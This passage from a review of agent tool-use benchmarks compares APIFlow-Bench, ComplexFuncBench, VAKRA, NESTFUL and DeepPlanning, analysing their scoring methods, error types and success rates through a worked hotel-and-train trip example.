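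The amount of context also grows faster than the tasks do. At 20 nodes, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 101 calls and GPT-5.4 averaged 214, against a minimum of about 37. By then, much of what the agents had to read was the record of their own failed attempts. Extra calls could also use up the action limit, which was 160 at 20 nodes and 200 at 25. Guo and colleagues note that some models might do better with a higher limit. The limit could partly explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 60.0% to 13.3%. It completed four of 30 puzzles at the final tier, but still solved an average of 74% of the nodes in each puzzle.

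The agents also got worse at using earlier results. At 5 nodes, when a tool needed another tool's output, most models supplied a value that came from that output in 77–90% of calls. At 20 nodes, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate, 52.6%, and weaker models were below 20%. This resembles the trouble models had with values in FuncBenchGen, although a model's average also falls when it guesses repeatedly at one difficult tool.

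### Twenty subtasks in fourteen calls

Each task in *APIFlow-Bench*, a benchmark from the API company Postman, starts with a failed API call, a truthful error message and a job to finish. In one, a nightly download fails because an access token has expired, and the agent must refresh the token and then fetch a current reading.

The tasks belong to 13 simulated API services, each with a storyline of up to 20 subtasks. The 467 tasks consist of 241 single subtasks and 226 chains. A chain of length n starts at the beginning of the storyline and has the nth subtask as its goal. The same subtask therefore appears both alone and at the end of a chain, with the same tools and simulated service. Nineteen models attempted every task five times for the July 2026 release.

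A chain of 20 has 20 subtasks in its storyline, but its dependency depth may be much smaller. The agent receives one short instruction, about the last subtask, and has to do earlier work only where that subtask, or a check on an earlier one, depends on it. The designers deliberately kept these dependencies sparse, so an efficient agent can skip much of the storyline. That is how successful runs can take a median of 14 calls.

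The models passed 92.9% of runs on single subtasks and 60.9% of runs on 20-subtask chains. For two of the eleven services, no model passed a 20-subtask chain in 190 attempts. The grader for those chains checks steps that the shortened instruction leaves out. A reference solution passes, so the chains are possible, but it is unclear whether they are hard or just badly specified. Without those two services, the success rate on 20-subtask chains is 74.4%.

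Most of the remaining drop also comes from two of the nine services left, on which models passed 4.2% and 17.9% of runs. Without these two, models passed 615 of 665 runs, or 92.5%, almost exactly the rate for single subtasks. So for seven of the eleven services, a chain of 20 was no harder than a single subtask, at least as the benchmark grades it.

In nearly all the failures on the two hard services, the agent left the simulated service in the correct state but then submitted a final answer that the grader rejected. The long run beforehand may have contributed to the wrong answers, but they could equally come from something peculiar to those two storylines. The scores at length ten have a similar pattern, with nine of the 19 models scoring exactly 75.0%, the score a model would get by always passing nine of the twelve services and always failing the other three.

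| Model | Single subtasks | Chains of 5 | Chains of 10 | Chains of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.9% | 92.3% | 75.0% | 72.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.0% | 92.3% | 68.3% | 69.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 95.6% | 98.5% | 75.0% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 76.7% | 67.7% | 45.0% | 43.6% |

The last column includes the two services that no model passed, so no model scored above 81.8% there. Each score in that column is based on only eleven storylines, and the confidence intervals of all 19 models overlap.

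Postman's *APIFlow-Bench 1.0 Leaderboard* has since grown to 24 models on the 20-subtask chains. Models passed 92.0% of runs on single subtasks that Postman labels medium and 93.1% on those it labels hard, so the difficulty labels predict very little. Scores fell on longer chains mostly because those chains included a few storylines that nearly every model failed. There is little sign that each extra step lowers scores by a small, steady amount.

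### Short tasks with untidy requests

In *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that "simple yet realistic user behaviors" challenge agents more than the artificially complex tasks that researchers build. After studying logs of real conversations, they identified three habits that make requests difficult. Users combine several small jobs in one message, leave out information they mentioned earlier, and switch between giving tasks, asking questions and chatting.

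WildToolBench has 256 conversations with four user tasks each. Experts rewrote the requests to sound natural, so that "What is the weather like in Shanghai today?" became "How about Shanghai?" after a question about Beijing. Some tasks need one tool, some need several, and others need none or require the agent to ask for missing information. Tasks average only 1.92 steps of tool use.

None of the 57 models handled all four tasks correctly in more than 15% of conversations. Gemini 2.0 Thinking did best at 14.45%, and GPT-5 managed 5.86%. These scores make the tasks look harder than they are, because one mistake fails the whole conversation. Gemini 2.0 Thinking got 61.0% of individual tasks right. Its accuracy fell from 78.1% on the first task to 63.7% on the second, 52.0% on the third and 50.4% on the fourth. Multiplying these four rates gives 13%, close to its score for whole conversations.

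The fall from the first task to the fourth supports Yu and colleagues' argument, because the later tasks need no more calls than the first but depend more on what came before. Accuracy also fell as users changed the type of request more often, by as much as 30% for some models. The researchers suggest that a model is influenced by its own earlier behaviour, so after one tool call it tends to make another even when the user only wants to chat. Added context does seem to hurt performance here, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the information the researchers deliberately left out of the later requests.

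The scoring is also strict. Human experts marked the correct calls and their dependencies, and a program listed every valid order. A harmless extra lookup can still count as an error. Redundant calls made up 31.7% of GPT-5's errors, so part of its low score may come from caution rather than misunderstanding the user.

In Yu and colleagues' breakdown, success also depends on the structure of the task. Among tasks that need several tools, Claude 4 Sonnet solved 54.8% of those with only parallel calls and 25.0% of those that mix parallel and dependent calls. No model in the main comparison scored higher on the mixed tasks. There are too few purely sequential tasks to say much about them. Every score on them is a multiple of 6.25%, which suggests there are only 16.

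TRAJECT-Bench gives better evidence than WildToolBench for Yu and colleagues' view that an unclear request does more damage than a complicated procedure, because it changes the wording of the request and keeps the required calls the same. Indirect wording lowered performance four times as much as dependent calls did. Yu and colleagues are therefore probably right about tasks of a few calls, but they have no long tasks to compare with, and the models they tested are from 2024 and 2025. AgentEscapeBench puzzles with 20 nodes need about 37 calls, and GPT-5.4, which solved nearly all of the smallest puzzles, failed almost half the time at that size, even with no user changing the subject.

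## Passing values from search to detail lookup, calculator and validator

For the trip for three, the agent uses four kinds of tool and has to pass information from each one to the next. The search supplies identifiers for the lookups and prices for the calculator. The lookups determine which hotel's price goes into the sum, and the validator needs the finished plan with its total. At each of these steps, the agent can pass on the wrong information without triggering an error message.

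### Search

A search takes conditions from the user's request and returns a list of candidates with a few facts about each. The agent must put each condition into the right parameter. Suppose the hotel search has one parameter for guest rating and another for star class, and the agent enters "at least 4.5" as a star class. The search then returns only five-star hotels. Hotel A may be missing from the list, and nothing in the results would show that it had been left out.

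A correct filter doesn't help if the agent sees only some of the results. If the search shows two hotels per page, cheapest first, the first page has C and B, and A, the only hotel that meets every requirement, is on the second. An agent that never requests the second page will either book a hotel that breaks a requirement or tell the travellers that no suitable hotel exists.

*ComplexFuncBench* (Zhong, Du and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 1,000 requests that need 5.07 calls on average, using 43 functions from the travel site Booking.com. Many arguments have to come from earlier responses. To find hotels with a pool and free wifi, the agent first calls a function that lists the available filters, then passes the codes `facility::433` and `facility::107` to the search. The responses can be so long that the researchers tested only models able to read 128,000 tokens at once.

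Two calls can differ in wording and still have the same effect, so the scoring program can't simply compare text. It checks each call against a human-written reference solution in three stages:

1. It checks the format: whether the function exists, whether every required parameter is there, and whether each value has the right type. A call that fails gets a specific error message, and the agent can try again.
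2. It pairs the remaining calls with the reference calls due at that point. It converts every call into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and chooses the one-to-one pairing with the greatest overall similarity.
3. It decides whether the two calls in each pair are equivalent. They are if they are identical, if the API returns the same response to both (as when one call states the default of one adult and the other omits it), or if GPT-4o judges that their values mean the same thing, such as "NY" and "New York".

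A call equivalent to a reference call gets the recorded response, and any other call gets a general error message. Reference calls that the agent has not yet made stay on the list for the next step, so an agent could send the trip's three searches one after another without penalty.

The annotators recorded only the shortest solution, so a sensible extra call, such as repeating a search with a looser filter, returns an error. They also deleted results that would have made a later argument ambiguous. For example, when a search for New York returned several location codes, they kept one. This gives each task a single right answer but removes a choice that real searches leave to the agent. The 1,000 requests are ten variants each of 100 call paths, so they amount to fewer than 1,000 independent tests.

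Wrong argument values were the most common error in the 2025 results, making up 78.8% of Qwen2.5-72B's errors. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 61.0% of the requests. Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning*, ran three smaller, newer models on 250 of the requests. GPT-5 mini solved 60.8%, Qwen3-32B 53.2% and gpt-oss-20b 47.6%. They counted a request as solved if at least two of three runs succeeded, so these scores are not directly comparable with the older one.

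The design of the tools also affects which mistakes agents make. In *VAKRA*, Naik, Murthi and colleagues (2026) turned databases from 62 domains into more than 8,000 APIs that run locally, and gave agents three styles of tool. The first is a set of nine general operations, such as filtering and aggregating. The second has 26 narrower tools with fewer parameters each. The third has about 116 endpoints per task, each answering one specific kind of question. The table gives the results of GPT-5.5, the strongest model they tested. Each row counts only the tasks that also passed the rows above it.

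| GPT-5.5 had the right... | 9 general tools | 26 narrower tools | About 116 endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| tools | 86.6% | 60.7% | 92.8% |
| argument names | 83.3% | 60.1% | 92.6% |
| argument values | 64.1% | 58.8% | 81.8% |
| final answer | 50.0% | 51.0% | 70.4% |

With the general tools, GPT-5.5 lost 19 points by filling in wrong values, which would include wrong filters. With the narrower tools, it lost 39 points by choosing the wrong tool and almost none by filling in wrong values. The final scores were nearly the same, so splitting up the tools moved the errors to an earlier stage without removing them. The endpoint questions look easier partly because they need one call each, compared with about four for the others.

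Naik and colleagues conclude that failures come mostly from language understanding, such as working out which customer a request refers to, and not from the mechanics of calling tools. Most of the failures with 26 tools occurred in choosing between similar tools, so their results support this conclusion only if that choice counts as language understanding.

### Detail lookup

A lookup takes an identifier from the search and returns facts that the search left out. In the trip example, these are the cancellation terms and the number of available rooms. The calculator uses none of these facts, so an agent can easily skip the lookup.

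*ComplexFuncBench* counts a skipped lookup as stopping early, meaning the agent answered before making every required call. Stopping early accounted for 19.7% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors and 21.0% of GPT-4o's.

VAKRA's scoring can detect a skipped lookup without requiring one particular path. The scoring program reruns every call the agent made and checks whether the combined responses contain everything in the reference solution's responses. A language model decides the unclear cases, and only runs that pass have their final answers judged. An agent that picked hotel A by luck would fail because its record would not include the cancellation terms. An agent that looked up the hotels in an unusual order, or looked up a fourth hotel, would pass.

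A lookup with the wrong identifier is harder to notice. If hotels A and B have the identifiers 7713 and 7731, an agent that swaps the last two digits while looking up A gets a normal response with B's details, which show only one free room. It would then reject A for having too few rooms and, after checking the other two hotels, report that no hotel qualifies. Benchmarks that score only the final plan would record this as a planning failure, although the agent reasoned correctly from the wrong record.

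*Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026) tests agents on APIs that sometimes mix sponsored entries into search results, as commercial services do. One agent searched for quick recipes and correctly showed the user only the genuine results. But when the user asked to see the fifth and seventh recipes, the agent fetched the details of two sponsored ones. It had listed the right names in its message but failed to match them to the right identifiers. Other agents made up identifiers. When the tool that lists a user's devices failed, one tried to play a film on devices 4, 3 and 2 in turn.

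An agent can also look up the right item and misuse the response. In *VeriTrip* (2026), a travel-planning benchmark, agents put details that didn't match the request into the final plan when they should have searched again. In the trip example, an agent might overlook that hotel B has only one free room. *VAKRA* counts misreadings like this separately from made-up details. Among the endpoint tasks where GPT-5.5 made the right calls but gave a wrong answer, it misread or cut short the response in 38.2% and added something that neither the request nor the response supported in 61.8%.

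The harder part of *VAKRA* consists of chains in which one call's output determines the next call. Some chains also include searches of document collections. IBM's *Introducing VAKRA* describes chains of three to seven steps, but the paper describes two to five. The paper reports that chains in the test set need 2.04 calls on average and at most five, so most of them pass a result from one call to the next only once.

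GPT-5.5 answered 52.4% of the API chains correctly, compared with 70.4% of the questions that needed one endpoint. It correctly answered 31.9% of the questions that combined APIs with documents and had no extra rules about which sources to use. Each type uses different questions, so these gaps do not exactly measure the effect of passing values between calls. Three annotators also rated a sample of 60 API chains, and 13% fell below the researchers' quality threshold.

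### Working out which tool supplies a value

To pass a value on, an agent has to know which tool produces it. Tool descriptions list inputs but often leave out outputs. Names can also mislead, because tools may use similar names for different things or different names for the same thing. In one flight service, the `entity_id` from an airport search is not the `sky_id` that a price calendar requires, though the two look interchangeable.

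Lee, Kim and Jo (2025) measured how well models can infer these connections in *In-N-Out*. Two experienced developers read the documentation of 550 APIs and labelled pairs of one API's output and another's input. They labelled a link strong if the output reliably supplies the input, weak if it only sometimes does (as when the text of a note happens to contain an email address), and absent otherwise. Models then used only the documentation to classify 300 pairs from each of two collections, 100 of each type.

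Among OpenAI's models, the lowest score was GPT-4o's 42.3%, on a collection of simulated apps called AppWorld, and the highest was GPT-4.1's 70.0%, on real web APIs from an early version of *NESTFUL*. *ToolGraph as a Q-Function for Test-Time Scaling of Tool-Use Agents* (2026) repeats the claim, based on these two scores, that models classify dependencies with 42.3 to 70.0% accuracy. That range describes four OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. Four open models in the same test scored between 30.0% and 57.3%. Guessing would score 33%.

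The test is also harder than ordinary tool use. Lee and colleagues filtered out obviously unrelated pairs, so the models saw only plausible ones. Even the developers disagreed about 28% of the web API pairs and 19% of the AppWorld pairs before discussing them. Part of the difficulty may come from the labelling conventions. Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, improved from 41.3% to 93.0% on AppWorld after training on other AppWorld pairs, but only to 52.3% after training on the web APIs. This suggests that much of what it learned was specific to AppWorld and its labels, and that the low scores of untrained models are not entirely due to failing to understand documentation.

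Better documentation helped agents somewhat. The documentation in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, omitted the tools' outputs, so Lee and colleagues added notes saying which tool supplies which input. In one airline task, GPT-4o had entered the flight's departure date as a passenger's date of birth. With the notes, it fetched the passenger's profile first. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 50% to 60% on the 50 airline tasks and from 60.9% to 62.6% on the 115 retail tasks.

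*Beyond Perfect APIs* measures how unclear documentation and awkward responses affect the accuracy of agents' calls. It adds one such problem at a time to 86 working functions and compares accuracy with and without it. The figures are averages over ten models, the newest from 2025.

| Quirk | Example | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual format rules | a parcel number must be written "UPS-16", not "16" | 66.3% | 58.5% |
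| Functions that sound alike | one "inventory" tool lists the user's devices, another a warehouse's stock | 48.0% | 43.4% |
| Notices in the response | a successful call also suggests other functions | 75.3% | 73.4% |
| Irrelevant results | sponsored entries in a search | 59.8% | 47.0% |

Irrelevant results reduced accuracy the most, by 12.8 points, or 21% of the original accuracy. The paper reports a 27.3% drop, which is the loss divided by the lower score.

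Agents can also miss dependencies that are clearly documented. The instructions told agents to make sure that a device was on before changing its colour, but Claude Sonnet 4 left out the call that switches it on in more than 30% of the conversations that needed it. Even a complete map of the dependencies would not show whether a particular value is correct. *ToolGraph as a Q-Function for Test-Time Scaling of Tool-Use Agents* used a dependency map to score possible next calls. Methods that used only the map did worse than simply ranking the tools by relevance, because they could not distinguish a correct call from the same call with a wrong argument. Adding a language model that read the actual arguments improved on the ranking by 8.3 points on average.

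### Calculator

The calculator adds and multiplies whatever numbers it receives, and the validator needs the result as the plan's total. If the agent chooses hotel A but leaves C's price in the sum, the total comes to 2,550 yuan instead of 2,910. If it multiplies the train fares by two rooms instead of three people, the total is 2,580. All three totals are under the 3,000-yuan limit, so a benchmark that only compares the agent's total with the budget will miss both mistakes. It has to recompute the total from the items in the plan.

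*NESTFUL* directly tests whether models can pass values from one call to the next. It has 1,415 sequences from maths problems, with an average of 5.1 calls, and 446 from programming tasks, with an average of 2.1. One problem asks for the radius of a circle that covers half of a square poster 3.4 feet wide. The reference solution chains four calls to compute the area of the square (11.56), half of that (5.78), the result divided by π (1.84), and the square root (1.36 feet). All the sequences run as code, so an evaluator can check the final number as well as the calls.

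The August 2024 version of GPT-4o reproduced the whole reference sequence in 28% of cases but reached the right answer in 60%, because many problems have more than one valid solution. Checking only the answer can miss skipped tool calls. When models worked one call at a time, some of them did part of the calculation themselves and still got the right number. An agent that added up the trip without the calculator and got 2,910 would also pass. To detect the skipped call, a program has to search the record for a calculator call with the right operands.

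On tasks with a single link between calls, the best models in *NESTFUL* were right about 75% of the time, but they did much worse with two or more links. They also struggled when one call needed the results of two others, as in the trip example, where the last addition needs both the hotel cost and the train cost. Some of this decline may come from the mixture of tasks, since the short sequences are mostly programming tasks and the long ones mostly maths. Some may also come from using labels in place of results, a format the researchers acknowledge the open models had probably never trained on. When Mixtral-8x22B could read each result before making the next call, its success rate rose from 7% to 30%, while DeepSeek-V3's rose only from 43% to 46%.

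Shrestha and colleagues tried to prevent wrong operands with software around the model. Their example is a request for the weather in Paris and Nice. After looking up Paris, the agent has the latitude and longitude that the forecast tool requires, but using them for Nice would return the weather in Paris. In their system, the model never writes an argument itself. It must point to the value's source in the conversation or an earlier response, and the software copies the value from there.

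The source requirement stops invented numbers, but a real price can still belong to the wrong hotel, so a second model then checks whether each result matches the request. With gpt-oss-20b, the full system solved 58.0% of the 250 *ComplexFuncBench* requests, compared with 47.6% for the ordinary agent. Removing the source requirement lowered the score by 3.6 points. Removing the second model lowered it by 1.6 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Most of the gain therefore came from other parts of the system, including a conventional planning program that works out the order of the calls.

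### Validator

The validator checks the finished plan and, unlike the other tools, may send the agent back to an earlier step. If the plan violates the cancellation rule, the agent has to choose another hotel, and if the train arrives too late, it has to choose another train. Either change alters the total, so the agent also has to run the calculator again.

An agent that never calls the validator submits hotel C. Another might call it, read that C has no free cancellation, and submit the plan anyway. A third might validate the correct plan, get no violations, and then switch to train T2 to save 180 yuan, so the clean report in its record is for a different plan from the one it submitted. A benchmark can catch all three mistakes by checking the submitted plan. To tell them apart, it also has to compare that plan with the one in the last validator call.

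A validator can only catch violations of the rules it checks. If the trip's validator checks cancellation but not the number of free rooms, it will approve hotel B, which cannot take the whole party. Rules can also be too strict. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied travel requests where the user would have accepted a trade-off they hadn't mentioned, such as a lower-rated restaurant with much cheaper meals. When a planner based on Gemini 3.6 Flash followed the stated conditions, a simulated user accepted its plan in 12% of the tasks, compared with 55% when the researchers added the trade-off to the conditions. The result does not show how common the problem is, because the researchers selected tasks that contained such a trade-off, but it does show that a user may reject a plan that satisfies every written rule.

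Offering a validator also changes what a benchmark measures. The trip has six pairings of a hotel with an outbound train, and only one is correct. An agent that picked a pairing at random would succeed one time in six. If it could check five pairings with a validator that covered every rule, it would always succeed without any lookups, because five rejections leave only one pairing.

With a larger task, an agent can't try everything, but its score still combines two abilities. Let $q$ be the chance that its first plan is valid and $r$ the chance that it fixes a rejected plan in one round of repair. If $r$ stays the same in every round, the chance of a valid plan after $k$ rounds is

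$$S_k = 1 - (1-q)(1-r)^k.$$

Suppose one model plans well but repairs badly ($q = 0.6$, $r = 0.1$) and another plans badly but repairs well ($q = 0.3$, $r = 0.5$). Without a validator, the first succeeds 60% of the time and the second 30%. After two rounds of repair, their success rates are 68% and 83%.

Which ranking is more useful depends on when mistakes are caught. A company whose booking system checks every order before accepting it should care more about the score with a validator, while the score without one is more relevant if mistakes are only discovered when the travellers reach the hotel. A benchmark can report both by scoring the first plan as well as the last. *CCTU* (2026), which tests tool use under constraints, similarly has a solve rate that accepts runs in which the agent broke a rule and then corrected itself, and a perfect solve rate that does not.

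## Compound constraints on the result

The plan for the three travellers has to meet requirements for minimum rating, cancellation, arrival time, number of rooms and budget. Researchers use the term compound constraints for requirements that a single solution must meet together. They apply to the result of a run, such as a booked trip or a full shopping cart, so the agent is free to choose which calls to make.

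### Kinds of constraint

A local constraint, such as the hotel's rating, applies to one item or step, while a global constraint, such as the total cost, applies to the whole solution. Either type can be explicit or implicit. The user states an explicit constraint in the request, while an implicit constraint appears only in tool results or follows from common sense. The trip for three includes both explicit and implicit constraints of each type.

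| | The user states it | The user does not state it |
|---|---|---|
| Local | The hotel has a rating of at least 4.5 | The hotel has enough rooms left for the party |
| Global | Trains and hotel together cost at most 3,000 yuan | The return train leaves on the day the hotel stay ends |

Explicit and implicit constraints can be hard to tell apart. The travellers say that they need two rooms, but only the lookup shows that hotel B has one left. DeepPlanning (Zhang et al.), which uses these categories, gives a similar case as an example of an implicit constraint. In that case, an agent tries to book a flight for four people when only two tickets remain.

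An agent can apply local constraints to one candidate at a time. With 100 hotels, 100 outbound trains and 100 return trains, that takes 300 checks. A budget applies to each combination of a hotel and two trains, and there are a million combinations, so the agent needs some way to narrow them down.

In the trip for three, the 3,000-yuan budget rules nothing out. A limit of 2,800 yuan would exclude the only pairing that meets the local constraints, which costs 2,910 yuan, and the right answer would be that no trip meets all the constraints.

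Meeting every constraint is also different from finding the best solution that meets them. Qin, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *COMPASS*, a benchmark of trips to American national parks, write the task as an optimization problem:

$$\min_{x \in \mathcal{X}} f(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i(x) = c_i, \quad h_j(x) \ge d_j.$$

Here $x$ is a plan, $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of all possible plans, and $f$ is the quantity the user wants to minimize, such as the price. The equations $g_i(x) = c_i$ cover exact requirements, such as two nights, and the inequalities cover limits, such as a minimum rating. A plan that satisfies all of them is feasible. A feasible plan with the lowest $f$ is optimal.

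The trip for three has only one feasible plan, so that plan is also the cheapest. Suppose the travellers drop the arrival-time requirement and ask for the cheapest trip. Hotel A now works with either train, at 2,910 yuan with T1 and 2,730 yuan with T2. An agent that proposes T1 meets every constraint but fails the request because T2 is cheaper.

### TravelPlanner

The best-known early test of this kind is TravelPlanner, which Xie and colleagues published in 2024. According to *VeriTrip*, its lasting contributions were a detailed format for travel requests and a set of rules for checking plans. TravelPlanner's plans schedule activities by day rather than by minute, and Zhang and colleagues consider its global constraints too coarse.

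TravelPlanner has since become much easier. In *Programming over Thinking* (2026), GPT-4o, a model from 2024, turned each request into a structured form and then wrote reusable functions that combine the options, filter them and deliver a plan. This method solved 93.1% of the tasks, far more than step-by-step reasoning in text. A program can easily check combinations against known rules, so a harder test has to make the agent find the facts and notice for itself which rules apply.

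*Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2026) added one-sentence constraints to four standard planning datasets, which halved the performance of four reasoning models.

### How DeepPlanning builds a task

DeepPlanning has 120 travel tasks, each in a Chinese and an English version, and 120 shopping tasks in English. In the travel sandbox, the agent has nine APIs for trains, flights, hotels, restaurants, attractions, place coordinates and road routes, with an average of 7,708 records per task. The shopping sandbox has 15 APIs for searching and filtering products, estimating delivery times, reading the user's profile, and adding items and coupons to a cart, with an average of 171 records. The travel data is real, but Zhang and colleagues invented the products to control how hard the choices are.

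They build each task backwards from a solution:

1. They take a skeleton from the database. For travel, this is a departure city, a destination and a date. For shopping, it is a set of items with a common theme, such as clothes and shoes for a spring trip.
2. They add requirements for the user to state, such as a flight that leaves after 7:00 or the highest-rated restaurant nearby.
3. They add obstacles that the agent can discover only by using the tools, such as a museum that closes on the planned day or a flight with few seats left.

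They then adjust the database until exactly one optimal solution remains. A language model turns the constraints into a conversational request, and human experts check that the request is clear and the solution is reachable.

In the shopping tasks, many obstacles involve coupons. Suppose a coupon takes 300 yuan off any order of at least 1,000 yuan. Shoes for 500 yuan and a jacket for 450 yuan cost 950 yuan, which is too little for the coupon. The same shoes with a jacket for 520 yuan cost 1,020 yuan before the coupon and 720 yuan after it. An agent that picks the cheapest suitable jacket therefore spends more in total. Requests may also leave out the user's clothing size or delivery address, which the agent has to look up in the user's profile.

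When a shopping task has a single best cart, a program can score an agent's cart by comparing it with that one. This can't work for a whole itinerary, since a lunch from 12:05 to 13:15 is as good as one from 12:10 to 13:20. At most, individual choices such as the hotel or the restaurant have a single best answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore score travel plans with rules instead of a reference plan.

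### How DeepPlanning scores a plan

The agent writes its itinerary as text, and a language model, Qwen-Plus-2507, converts it into a fixed structure that code then evaluates. If the converter misreads a line, the agent may lose points. The code first runs 21 checks in eight dimensions to determine whether the plan could work for anyone.

| Dimension | What the code checks |
|---|---|
| Route | the trip has the right length, returns to its starting city and has no gaps between cities |
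| Sandbox | every hotel, attraction, meal and transport link exists in the database |
| Structure | each day has the necessary meals, attractions and accommodation |
| Time | activities do not overlap, and transfers are long enough |
| Business hours | attractions and restaurants are open at the planned time |
| Duration | visits and meals last a reasonable time |
| Cost | the total adds up |
| Diversity | meals and attractions vary |

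A dimension counts only if all its checks pass. If a plan passes $k$ of the eight dimensions, its commonsense score is $k/8$. Its personalized score $p$ is 1 if the plan meets every requirement that the user stated, and 0 otherwise. The composite score is the average of the two:

$$\text{composite} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{k}{8} + p\right).$$

Case accuracy is much stricter. A plan counts as correct only if $k = 8$ and $p = 1$.

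In a sample plan from Zhang and colleagues, the travellers reach the Nanjing Museum at 08:37 and wait until it opens at 09:00. If they started their visit at 08:37, the plan would fail the business-hours dimension, and its case accuracy would be zero even though its composite score would still be 93.75%. *HyperMCTS* (Xiao, Moudhgalya and colleagues, 2026) shows a real plan of this kind, which scored 93.8% but failed because it included the same attraction twice.

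For shopping, the match score is the share of the reference products that the agent put in the cart, and case accuracy requires the whole cart to match. As Zhang and colleagues describe them, both measures compare only products, so an agent that chose all the right products but forgot to apply the coupon would apparently still pass.

### From 85.8% to 35.0%

GPT-5.2 at high reasoning had the best results in January 2026. Its travel plans averaged a composite score of 85.8%, but only 35.0% were fully correct. Zhang and colleagues conclude from gaps like this that agents struggle to turn individually correct actions into a coherent plan.

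Part of the gap is simple arithmetic, because a plan has to pass nine tests at once: the eight dimensions and the user's own requirements. GPT-5.2 passed an average of 88.5% of the dimensions, and 83.3% of its plans met all the user's requirements. If failures on the nine tests were independent, the chance of passing them all would be the product of the nine pass rates. The individual rates for the eight dimensions are not in the main results, but a product of numbers with a fixed average is largest when they are all equal. The chance is therefore at most

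$$0.885^8 \times 0.833 \approx 0.31.$$

The last column of the table gives the same upper limit for other models. All models in the table used reasoning. The result for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from the leaderboard that Zhang and colleagues updated in March 2026.

| Model | Commonsense | Personalized | Composite | Fully correct | Limit if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (high) | 88.5% | 83.3% | 85.8% | 35.0% | 31% |
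| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 86.1% | 80.3% | 83.2% | 61.5% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.3% | 70.9% | 75.1% | 22.7% | 11% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 78.7% | 65.9% | 72.3% | 18.9% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.1% | 57.7% | 62.4% | 5.9% | 2% |

GPT-5.2 did slightly better than the limit, so unrelated errors are enough to explain the gap between its composite score of 85.8% and its case accuracy of 35.0%. The gap alone is therefore weak evidence that the model is especially bad at combining correct parts. It may still have this weakness, because several of the nine tests, such as time and cost, already depend on the whole plan.

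Claude Opus 4.5 produced twice as many correct plans as the limit allows, and Claude Opus 4.6 produced two and a half times as many. Their errors must cluster, with many in some plans and none in others. One likely reason is that tasks differ in difficulty. For the three models that Zhang and colleagues examined, composite scores fell as trips grew from two days to seven. Some errors also cause others. For example, a train that arrives later than the plan assumes can make the schedule wrong and cause the traveler to miss a museum that closes early.

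The two averages also rank the strongest models differently. GPT-5.2 has the higher composite score, but Claude Opus 4.6 produces far more correct plans. Every correct plan passes all eight dimensions, so the scores in the table imply that GPT-5.2's incorrect plans, which are 65% of its total, average $(0.885 - 0.350)/0.650$, or 82%. That is about 6.6 of the eight dimensions. Claude Opus 4.6's incorrect plans average only 64%, or 5.1 dimensions. Because GPT-5.2's incorrect plans are closer to correct on average, a user who can fix a nearly correct plan may get more out of GPT-5.2 than its case accuracy suggests.

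GPT-5.2 got 35.0% of the travel plans and 54.2% of the shopping carts fully right at high reasoning, but only 0.4% and 8.6% with reasoning turned off.

The shopping results are less settled, because Zhang and colleagues changed several tasks in March 2026 and corrected some wrong reference answers.

| Model | Correct carts, January 2026 | Correct carts, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.7% | 61.6% |
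| GPT-5.2 (high) | 54.2% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | not run | 56.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.0% | 51.4% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 44.2% | 42.1% |

Gemini 3 Flash gained ten points when the answer key was corrected, so corrections can matter as much as a change of model. When a benchmark accepts exactly one answer, an error in the reference cart fails every agent that shops correctly. The shopping and travel domains also have little in common. Gemini 3 Flash had the best corrected shopping score but got only 5.9% of the travel plans right.

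### What went wrong in 140 failed runs

Arithmetic on averages can't show why a plan failed, so Zhang and colleagues also annotated 140 failed runs by Claude Opus 4.5 with thinking, 80 on travel tasks and 60 on shopping tasks. They sorted the errors into three groups:

- Information errors: the agent skipped a necessary query, used the wrong tool or arguments, or retrieved a fact and then misstated it, such as writing 150 yuan for a price of 100.
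- Local reasoning errors: the agent had the right information but broke an explicit or implicit constraint at one decision.
- Global errors: the parts did not fit together, because activities overlapped, the meals were too repetitive, or the agent missed the cheapest combination of items and coupons.

In the trip for three, an agent that books hotel C without looking it up makes an information error. An agent that sees hotel B has one free room and books it anyway breaks an implicit constraint.

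Global errors were the most common, with 101 in travel and 52 in shopping. Errors on implicit constraints numbered 86 in travel and 21 in shopping. These are counts of errors, not runs. The 80 failed travel runs averaged about 1.3 global errors each, but the number of runs with at least one can't be determined from these counts.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents find implicit constraints harder to detect than explicit ones. The counts alone don't establish this, because a travel plan can break unstated rules in many more places than stated ones. Every restaurant has opening hours, while the user might state only one or two wishes about food. A fair comparison would need the error rate per constraint. The error groups also overlap. An agent that never looks up the travel time between two places may schedule overlapping activities, and an annotator could attribute the failure to either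 the skipped query or the schedule. The annotation covers one model, so other models may fail differently.

### Newer scores and repeated attempts

In January 2026, the best model got 35.0% of the travel plans right, and by March Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 61.5%. The leaderboard has no model from later in the year, so its top score is probably out of date.

More recent experiments have raised the scores of smaller or cheaper models by giving them several attempts. In *HyperMCTS*, published in September 2026, Xiao and colleagues used a form of Monte Carlo tree search. The agent tries different decisions and completes a plan from each. A verifier scores each plan from 0 to 1, and the scores guide which decisions the agent explores next.

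Ordinary tree search treats choosing a flight and then a hotel as unrelated to choosing the same two in reverse order. Xiao and colleagues added a shared record of how each group of decisions had scored, regardless of order, so that the search can use results from one path on others.

| Model | Travel, one attempt | Travel, with search | Shopping, one attempt | Shopping, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
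| Qwen3.6-27B | 10.4% | 33.8% | 46.7% | 60.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.4% | 30.4% | 41.7% | 52.5% |
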